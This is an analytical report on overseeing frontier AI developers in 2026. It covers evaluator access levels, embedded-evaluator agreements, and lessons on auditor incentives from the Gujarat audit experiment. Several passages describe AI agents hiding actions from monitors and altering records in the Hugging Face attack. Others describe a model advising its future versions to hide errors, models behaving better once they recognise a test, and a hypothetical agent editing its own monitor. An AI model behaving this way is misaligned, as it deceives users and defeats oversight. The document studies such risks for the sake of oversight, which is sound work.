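The executives of a bank or hospital usually know much less about a model than its developer's executives do. For *Governance of AI* (2025), the consultancy Deloitte surveyed nearly 700 directors and executives in 56 countries. Two-thirds said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79% in its previous survey, and 31% said AI wasn't on the board's agenda. Deloitte sells advice on the subject, so it has an interest in finding that boards know little, and a board with "limited" knowledge could still know enough for its purposes. But people rarely understate their own board's competence, so boards may know no more than these answers suggest.

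Executives can also underestimate how much AI their staff use. For *Superagency in the workplace* (2025), McKinsey, another consultancy, asked American executives what share of employees used generative AI for at least 30% of their daily work. The executives estimated 4%, but 13% of employees said they did. Employees may have exaggerated, but a board can't oversee tools it doesn't know are in use.

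The head of an organisation may not know whether its staff use AI. Before a football match in Birmingham in November 2025, West Midlands Police in England gave the local safety committee a report on supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report mentioned an earlier match against West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable told a parliamentary committee that the force didn't use AI and that the mistake came from an internet search. In January 2026 he apologised and said he had since learned that the mistake came from Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. He had apparently believed what he told Parliament, and the people around him either hadn't known or hadn't told him.

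Governments have trouble judging suppliers as well. In 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that applies penalties to people on welfare. The department accepted and published the report. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a judge. Deloitte admitted using a generative AI tool and repaid part of its fee. The department said the recommendations were unaffected, which may be true. But it had missed errors that an outsider could find by looking up the footnotes, and a flaw in how a developer trained a model would be far harder to find.

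A shortage of technical staff probably contributes to such failures. In March 2025, the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that about half the jobs advertised in the civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns the year before had gone unfilled. In Australia, Scarlet Wilcock, a researcher who had studied one of Services Australia's earlier models for finding welfare overpayments, said in Information Age's *Centrelink defends AI pilots* that there were "genuine questions" about whether the agency could deliver AI lawfully and ethically.

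Some public bodies are more capable buyers, and can know enough to use a model for one purpose even if they can't judge the model as a whole. The Government Digital Service (GDS), for example, couldn't check how Anthropic had trained Claude, but its own tests put it in a good position to judge whether GOV.UK Chat was fit to answer questions about childcare.

### Why an airline's chief executive needn't understand turbines

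The best reply to the argument that AI systems are insecure because decision-makers don't understand them is that leaders everywhere depend on technology they don't understand. Few airline chief executives could design a jet engine or predict how one might fail, yet flying is extremely safe, so a leader's lack of understanding isn't enough on its own to make a system dangerous.

Airlines can delegate safely because other institutions have already done much of the judging. The table compares four of these institutions with what exists for frontier AI.

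| Safeguard | Airlines | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | A regulator must approve each type of aircraft and engine before airlines can use it | No regulator certifies a model before its developer uses it internally |
| Incident reporting | The law requires reports of accidents and serious incidents, and staff can report smaller problems confidentially | A few laws require reports, mostly of severe harm |
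| Operating record | Common engine types have run for many millions of hours | Public models see heavy use but change often, and internal models have no public record |
| Specialists who can stop operations | A licensed engineer must sign an aircraft off after maintenance, and a captain can refuse to fly | No licence exists, and the power to stop a test depends on the employer |

These safeguards weaken step 3. An airline executive can ask whether the regulator has certified the engine and whether a licensed engineer has signed the plane off. She can understand the answers, so she doesn't have to work out which engineer understands turbines best. A chief executive at an AI company who asks whether a model is safe gets a judgment she has to interpret.

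Incident reporting for AI is just beginning. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. But most of the incidents listed in the law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in that physically hurt nobody might not count. People in aviation learn a great deal from near misses, and an agent that reaches the internet without permission is the AI equivalent of one.

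Operating records are also more useful in aviation because its failures are easy to recognise. A twin-engined airliner may fly up to three hours from the nearest airport only if its engines shut down in flight no more than about once in 50,000 engine-hours. By the 3/n rule, an engine type would need about 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown to demonstrate that rate. A hundred such planes, each flying ten hours a day, would log that many in 75 days, and their pilots would notice any shutdown. A popular AI model builds up a record even faster, but its failures can go unnoticed, as the Medicare breach did among OpenAI's billions of runs.

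On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had a say in whether the test continued, much as an aircraft engineer decides whether a plane can leave. However, the engineer works from a manual that lists which faults rule out a flight, and she can lose her licence if she ignores it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests the earlier rules weren't clear enough.

Airlines also benefit from independent accident investigators, such as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the United States, which can demand evidence. METR's investigators saw what OpenAI agreed to show them. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter called for "NTSB-level access", required by law if developers won't grant it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*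 reports that METR wants investigators to be allowed to interview staff and run the models themselves.

Even aviation's safeguards can fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The American regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing, and Boeing hadn't described the software in its pilots' manuals. The airlines' executives had trusted the certificate more than it deserved. Regulators then kept the plane grounded in the United States for 20 months. No one outside a frontier developer has similar power over a model the developer is testing internally.

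### Where the argument holds

The argument is most convincing for new frontier models that developers use internally. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack mostly ran on an unreleased research model. No outsider had certified the model, no customer had used it, and its first serious failure harmed another company. In such cases, decision-makers have little to rely on besides understanding the system themselves or knowing whom to believe.

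The argument that decision-makers need a security mindset is much weaker for a system like GOV.UK Chat. The chatbot's mistakes about childcare can cost a family money, but the Government Digital Service can find and correct many of them, and the director responsible can learn from these errors without a security mindset.

The argument goes too far if it implies that only technical experts should be in charge. Many hospitals, banks and airlines are run well by people who are not technical experts. Technical experts also get things wrong. OpenAI employed some of the world's leading specialists, and many of the managers who approved the Challenger launch were engineers.

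The incidents of 2026 also support some steps better than others. OpenAI's leaders did resume unsafe testing, apparently in good faith, and what followed surprised even specialists. But there is little public evidence that the leaders had listened to the wrong experts. They would not have learned about the message board by judging their advisers better, but they might have if the team that saw it in May had been required to report it to them.

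## What outside evaluators can see and publish

How much outside evaluators can check depends on how much a developer lets them see. An outside evaluator reading the logs of OpenAI's internal tests in late May might have spotted the agents' messages and warned the company's leaders, but one who could only put questions to a finished model could not have. The table lists four levels of access, with an example of a safety claim that each can support.

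| Access | What the evaluator can examine | A safety claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a finished model | Its answers and actions, and sometimes its written reasoning | "The model refused every request for help with a weapon in this test" |
| Model internals | The billions of numbers that make up the model, and its activity as it runs | "Brief retraining doesn't bring back the abilities we removed" |
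| Training data and earlier versions | What the model learned from, what earned it rewards and how its behaviour changed | "Training did not reward the model for hiding mistakes" |
| Company records and staff | Logs, monitoring systems, incident reports and the people who made the decisions | "Our monitors cover all internal use, and staff act on the alerts" |

### Queries to a finished model

With black-box access, an evaluator can send requests to a model and see its responses but can't look inside it. This is enough to prove that a model can do something, since a model that breaks into a test network even once has the ability to do so. A failure proves much less because, as Stein-Perlman argued about Anthropic's software tests, the testers may not have tried hard enough.

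*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument against relying on queries. An evaluator who can only send queries has to guess which ones will reveal problems, since she can't try them all. She also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot won't answer a question about a virus, she may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the question. A developer can also train a model to refuse the requests that evaluators are known to use, which improves its test results but may leave the dangerous ability in place.

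Some forms of query access show evaluators more than others. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. Reading the reasoning can reveal that a model reached a good score by cheating. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before it was published. METR disclosed this, so readers knew that OpenAI could have removed something, but not whether it had.

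Time also limits what evaluators can do. Some have had more than 20 working days with a model before its release, but others have had less than a week, which leaves little time to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

### Model internals

White-box access lets an evaluator study the model's inner workings. She can calculate which small changes to a request push the model hardest towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing at inputs. She can also briefly retrain a copy on a few harmful examples. If a supposedly missing ability comes back quickly, the model probably already had it and had only been trained not to show it. Evaluators need this kind of evidence to judge whether safeguards would survive a determined attacker or the theft of the model.

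Developers worry that an evaluator with a copy of the model could leak it. Casper and colleagues suggest that evaluators could work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that runs their tools without giving them a copy of the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argue for giving evaluators more than query access, and discuss how to protect both evaluators and the developer's data when evaluators work remotely.

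Evaluators can look inside some Chinese models more easily than inside Claude or GPT. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models that involved no company. METR didn't need permission because anyone can download those models. But a download doesn't include the training data or any record of how the developer uses the model internally.

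### Training data and earlier versions

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. But according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before its public release.

Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing only finished products could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. The agents mostly ran on an unreleased research model, so an evaluator who waited for the release would have tested a different model, after the damage was done. Apollo wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it benefits from this conclusion, but OpenAI's own timeline supports it.

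An early checkpoint might not have been enough either, because the agents attacked as a group, and a single copy of the model answering questions on its own could have looked harmless. Apollo similarly says that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

Earlier versions of a model are most useful for tracing where a behaviour came from. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. If a finished model leaves no such notes, training may have removed the behaviour or only made it harder to detect. An evaluator who can compare checkpoints and see what training rewarded has a better chance of telling which.

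Testing also has to continue after release. The UK AI Security Institute recommends testing when a model is more capable than earlier ones, and again when a developer adds tools such as web search or makes a major update. This would help users who can't tell when a model has changed.

### Company records and staff

Many safety claims are about the company as well as the model, such as a claim that its monitors would catch an agent misbehaving. METR and Redwood Research tested this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each and access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Questioning a model could not have revealed this flaw, because it was in the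 monitoring system.

OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. They said they expected more openness in future.

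Other developers have also given outsiders some access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from agents that developers use internally. METR told readers that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A statement like this is useful because METR can judge the importance of redacted passages that readers haven't seen.

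### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI and said evaluators would have "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

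Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent of the developer, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
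- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and be able to speak directly to the developer's board. The developer may redact only to protect certain critical interests, and only within a time limit.
- Developers should not be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for example by suing them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

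The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Stephen Casper, and people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio who signed in a personal capacity. All three organisations have since worked with Anthropic or OpenAI under the new arrangements. Evaluators naturally want more access and protection for themselves, but they are also most likely to know what they have lacked.

The negotiations that followed were harder than the pledges suggested. Both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, according to Reuters' sources. They feared evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Another was to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

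Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was seeking only the right to redact confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

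Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It intends to share details that are important enough, after internal approval. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. METR's other researchers can't see the team's work, even if they are working with Anthropic on something else.

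Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction is excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review.

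The METR terms come close to what Amodei promised, but the SecureBio terms don't, because an evaluator who needs approval to publish is under editorial control. Anthropic's reason is that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship with the company. Requiring approval may be sensible, since an inexperienced evaluator could reveal something dangerous by accident. But it means readers of a favourable report from the lowest tier can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

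Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what the company understands about its systems and what evaluators understand. Even if Anthropic closes that gap, the public will still know less than the evaluators. The parent who uses GOV.UK Chat will have better reason to believe what METR writes about Claude, but she won't see most of the evidence.

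### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz report that it chose four organisations and gave each different work.

| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
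| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a further test of its monitoring systems |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests after training miss, and how to improve them |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims:

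1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims, and in each it will list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. According to UA.News, OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

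OpenAI's rules on talking to staff are stricter than Anthropic's. Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. What employees say is also hard to publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it can't use information from these discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

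Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored an alert. If Apollo finds the alert in the logs with no response, it can report this. If it finds no evidence in the logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what she said. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but can't publish the engineer's claim. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But an engineer who isn't on the approved list, and who knows OpenAI will hear that she approached Apollo, may well decide to keep quiet.

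Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it will probably give the public less evidence than the work of Apollo or METR.

### Whether the terms meet the pledges

The table compares the Forum's conditions with Anthropic's terms for METR and OpenAI's for Apollo.

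| Subject | AI Evaluator Forum | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Same access as senior risk assessors | Roughly the same access as risk assessors, with three exclusions | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Staff | Private conversations with relevant staff | Staff encouraged to share information | Approved staff, others only once OpenAI is involved |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, with limited redactions | No veto, but narrow redactions | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact the evidence |
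| Openness about limits | Full account of access and terms | METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can explain limits and the effect of redactions |

OpenAI's terms fall short of employee-like access. In an NPR story that Boise State Public Radio republished, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, formerly OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, said the company was quietly retreating from an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other safety employees, so he may have a grievance, but he knows better than most how the company works with evaluators.

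OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. A cautious start is reasonable, especially for work this sensitive. But Altman made the promise when there were no standards either, so their absence doesn't explain why OpenAI is now offering less.

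Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had chosen good evaluators. He noted that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, which six technology companies voluntarily signed in September, but did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The Accord is less demanding than that pledge. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes it as including a promise to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, which could mean anything from letting the evaluator query a model for a week to giving them a desk in the developer's office.

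Some critics also think the teams are too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of established practice. Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in talks with other organisations.

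Krell is right that METR's six employees can't check everything, but they can investigate a few important claims thoroughly. If they choose those claims without warning, the developer's staff have a reason to keep all their records in order. Small teams therefore need more freedom to choose what to examine. METR's agreement with OpenAI lets it set its own priorities, but only within one training run.

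### A redacted finding

METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, based on employee interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data. Anthropic had begun this work with METR before its September pledge and treats it as separate from the embedded programme. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up probably came from AI itself. METR's team had some disagreements about this.

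The report is only modest evidence of how Anthropic would react to a finding that was bad for business. The finding that its research was speeding up was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just called for a slower pace, so the report might suggest that METR was free to embarrass its host. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and the finding may have pleased investors.

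Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could present its estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made it harder for others to check METR's work. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have harmed Anthropic commercially and helped other developers go faster too. The second reason is serious, but both reasons favour the same redactions, so readers can't easily tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for profit.

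An earlier METR review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, shows how evaluators can partly make up for redactions. METR reports that it had seen a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of a risk report. It tried to tell readers wherever its conclusions relied on evidence they couldn't see.

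### Testing one claim

Apollo Research's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use illustrates what each level of access adds. Its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) is about whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to align and control them or their successors, as a coding agent would if it secretly edited the program monitoring it. Suppose OpenAI makes this claim about one model's internal use over four months.

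With only the ability to query the model, Apollo could imitate OpenAI's internal tools and give the model a chance to switch off a monitor. If the model switched it off, the claim would look doubtful. If it didn't, Apollo would learn something about how the model tends to behave, but nothing directly about what it did during those four months.

With access to the model's internals, Apollo could look for signs that the model had recognised the imitation as a test. Researchers could then try suppressing those signs to see whether the model still behaved well. With the training data and earlier versions, Apollo could check whether training had ever rewarded the model for getting around a control, and could test the versions that staff had used. This evidence would make subversion seem more or less likely, but it would still be circumstantial.

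Apollo needs records of internal use to get direct evidence, but there may be far too many to read. Six people who each read 50 records a day would read 24,000 in 80 working days. If they chose the records at random, recognised every attempt at subversion and found none, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 8,000 by the 3/n rule. If the model had run 10 million times, a rate that high would mean 1,250 attempts.

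Apollo would therefore need software to search all the records. Suppose it plants some fake attempts and finds that the software catches 80% of them. If the model made one real attempt, the software would have a 20% chance of missing it. If the model made three, and the software had a separate 80% chance of catching each, the chance of missing them all would be only 0.8%. But a model might use the same trick every time, and then the chance of missing all three could be as high as 20%. Real attempts may also be subtler than the fakes.

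Some attempts might leave no record to search. METR and Redwood found that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to alter records of what they had done. Other attempts might look like ordinary bugs. An employee might know about an attempt but not be on the approved list. Apollo's conclusion also would not cover models or periods outside its agreement.

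Apollo would also have to decide what counts as an attempt. According to ITPro, California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Some of these could be subversion and others careless shortcuts by agents. The Hugging Face agents were taking a test, so Apollo might assess similar behaviour under its claim about tests. A reader who looked only at the claim about internal use could then miss it.

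A single clear case would refute the claim, but even excellent access couldn't prove it. At most, Apollo could honestly report that it found no attempts in the records OpenAI supplied for one model and period, using a method that caught 80% of planted examples. This is weaker than "never", but more useful than OpenAI's word alone because readers would know how hard Apollo had looked.

### Limits that access does not remove

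Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that this awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in some experimental models. Some models looked for the files used to grade them. When researchers reduced the awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased, so models may behave well in tests partly because they recognise them as tests.

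*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to reason about rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests, which could account for some of the improvement. Apollo argues that evaluators therefore need access to model internals, but this access helps only if they can interpret what they find. Records of real use avoid part of the problem, although a model may also behave differently if it knows it is being monitored.

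Evaluation methods are immature too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to learn from a test how a system will behave outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers can't yet evaluate even simple AI systems well, and that results become less accurate as evaluations move from a single model to groups of agents. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed other AI agents to search the records, and that those agents have to be evaluated as well. Testing can also be expensive. On one hacking benchmark, several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars each to evaluate.

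Scientists usually guard against weak methods by repeating each other's work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said trust in a test result depends largely on whether others can reproduce it, according to Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*. Embedded evaluation makes results harder to reproduce. METR examines internal data that Anthropic doesn't publish, so hardly anyone else can repeat METR's analysis.

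Too few people also seem able to do the work, and there seems to be no agreed way to recognise them. Solaiman said that evaluators' qualifications need to be much more standardised, and some critics mocked Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Apollo Research has argued that outside organisations can build rare expertise by working with several developers. Developers that stop evaluators from working at two companies at once will protect their secrets but make that expertise harder to acquire and share.

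Embedded evaluators depend on the developer for most of their evidence. Apollo Research acknowledges that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly learn. Evaluators may recognize a suspicious log, but they might never learn of one that the company forgot to mention or didn't keep. They could look for gaps by comparing the logs with records of computing use, or ask several engineers separately about the same incident, though the interviews are much less useful if the company chooses the engineers.

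## Who appoints, pays and backs the evaluators

An evaluator that finds a serious fault may still report that a model is safe, because telling the truth can cost it money. Suppose a developer hires an evaluator, which discovers that the developer's safeguards don't work. The evaluator can fail the developer and lose its future business, or give it a false pass and hope nobody finds out. If it cares only about money, it will report the failure only when:

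p × L > F

Here p is the chance that someone exposes a false pass, L is what the evaluator would lose if that happened, and F is the future business it would lose by giving the client a failing result. The table shows a hypothetical evaluator whose L is $20 million.

| Situation | p | p × L | F | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays, exposure unlikely | 5% | $1 million | $2 million | False pass |
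| Developer chooses and pays, exposure more likely | 15% | $3 million | $2 million | Truth |
| Random assignment and a common fund, exposure unlikely | 5% | $1 million | $0.1 million | Truth |

In the last row, an independent body assigns evaluators at random and pays them a fixed fee from a common fund. The developer can't dismiss an evaluator for giving it a failing result, and a reputation for leniency brings in no extra work. F may not fall quite to zero, since the evaluator's staff might hope for jobs at the developer. But if F is $100,000, an honest report earns the evaluator more than a false one whenever the chance of exposure is above 0.5%, compared with 10% before. A common fund would achieve much less if the developer could still pick a different evaluator the next year.

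The formula treats an evaluator as a single person, which can be misleading. In 2000, the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, less than 1% of its revenue. When Enron's fraud came to light, Andersen collapsed. For the whole firm, F was tiny compared with L, but the partners in Houston who ran the Enron account depended heavily on that one client.

People can also bias a judgement without meaning to. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Funding can also bias evaluators against developers, since an evaluator whose donors are alarmed about AI might gain from reporting bad news. A common fund therefore works best if the people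 who run it have no stake in the result.

### An experiment on factory audits in India

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

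Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which had four parts:

- Assignment: the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- Payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, almost twice the average of 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
- Back-checks: engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
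- Accuracy pay: in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

To measure how honest audits were under the old system, the researchers also sent back-checkers to some of the other plants without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious or because auditors saw no need to report anything lower. The new system cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

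In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firms reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement wasn't because the new system attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

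In the formula, random assignment and central payment lowered F, and back-checks raised p. The experiment can't show how much each part contributed because the researchers introduced them together, although other evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. With back-checks alone, an auditor who wanted to be rehired would still gain from being lenient. Assignment would do little good if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

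The trial lasted only two years, and the auditors were paid with money raised for the research, so it doesn't show that plants or taxpayers would fund such a system permanently. In a given year, around 30% of plants in each group filed no audit. But the trial is a rare case in which researchers changed auditors' incentives and then checked both the auditors' reports and the harm the audits were meant to reduce.

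### Few developers and few evaluators

AI evaluators may face stronger pressure than Gujarat's auditors because they have fewer possible clients. An audit team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost one client lost about 7% of its work. An evaluator that split its work equally among four frontier developers would lose 25% if one of them left.

Refusing fees reduces a developer's leverage over an evaluator but doesn't eliminate it. METR has relied on donations and has said that it didn't charge developers for its evaluations, yet a developer could still punish it by withdrawing access to models. For an organisation that exists to study frontier models, that could be worse than losing a fee.

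The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 is an attempt to address several of these pressures. Its signatories say evaluators should refuse any payment that depends on their findings, have funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, would struggle to meet the last condition because the two companies set up a joint business group in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude.

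Random assignment is harder when evaluators specialise, since drawing lots could send SecureBio's biologists to look for deceptive behaviour. A public body could instead draw lots among the organisations qualified for each subject. If only one was qualified, the body could appoint it and keep most of the benefit, which comes from taking the choice away from the developer.

Back-checks are harder still for AI. The engineers in Gujarat could sample the same chimney with the same equipment, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to subvert its developer. If one evaluator finds a danger and another doesn't, the second may have been dishonest, or it may have had less time, used weaker tools or tested a slightly different version. A mismatch is more informative when the claim is narrow, such as that a developer has fixed a particular flaw in its monitoring system, because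 a second evaluator could check that in much the same way as the first.

Regulators could also test evaluators with planted faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying for a check secretly changes something and sees whether the checker reports it. For example, a regulator could add a fake security breach to the records an evaluator receives. If the evaluator misses it, the regulator has evidence of poor work without knowing how dangerous the model is. But an evaluator that could tell planted faults from real ones could report only the planted ones.

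### How regulators become dependent

Anthropic modeled its embedded evaluators on bank examiners, who are better protected than METR's team. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gets most of its money from fees it charges all of them, much like the common fund in Gujarat. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and the law entitles them to see its records. METR has access to Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed.

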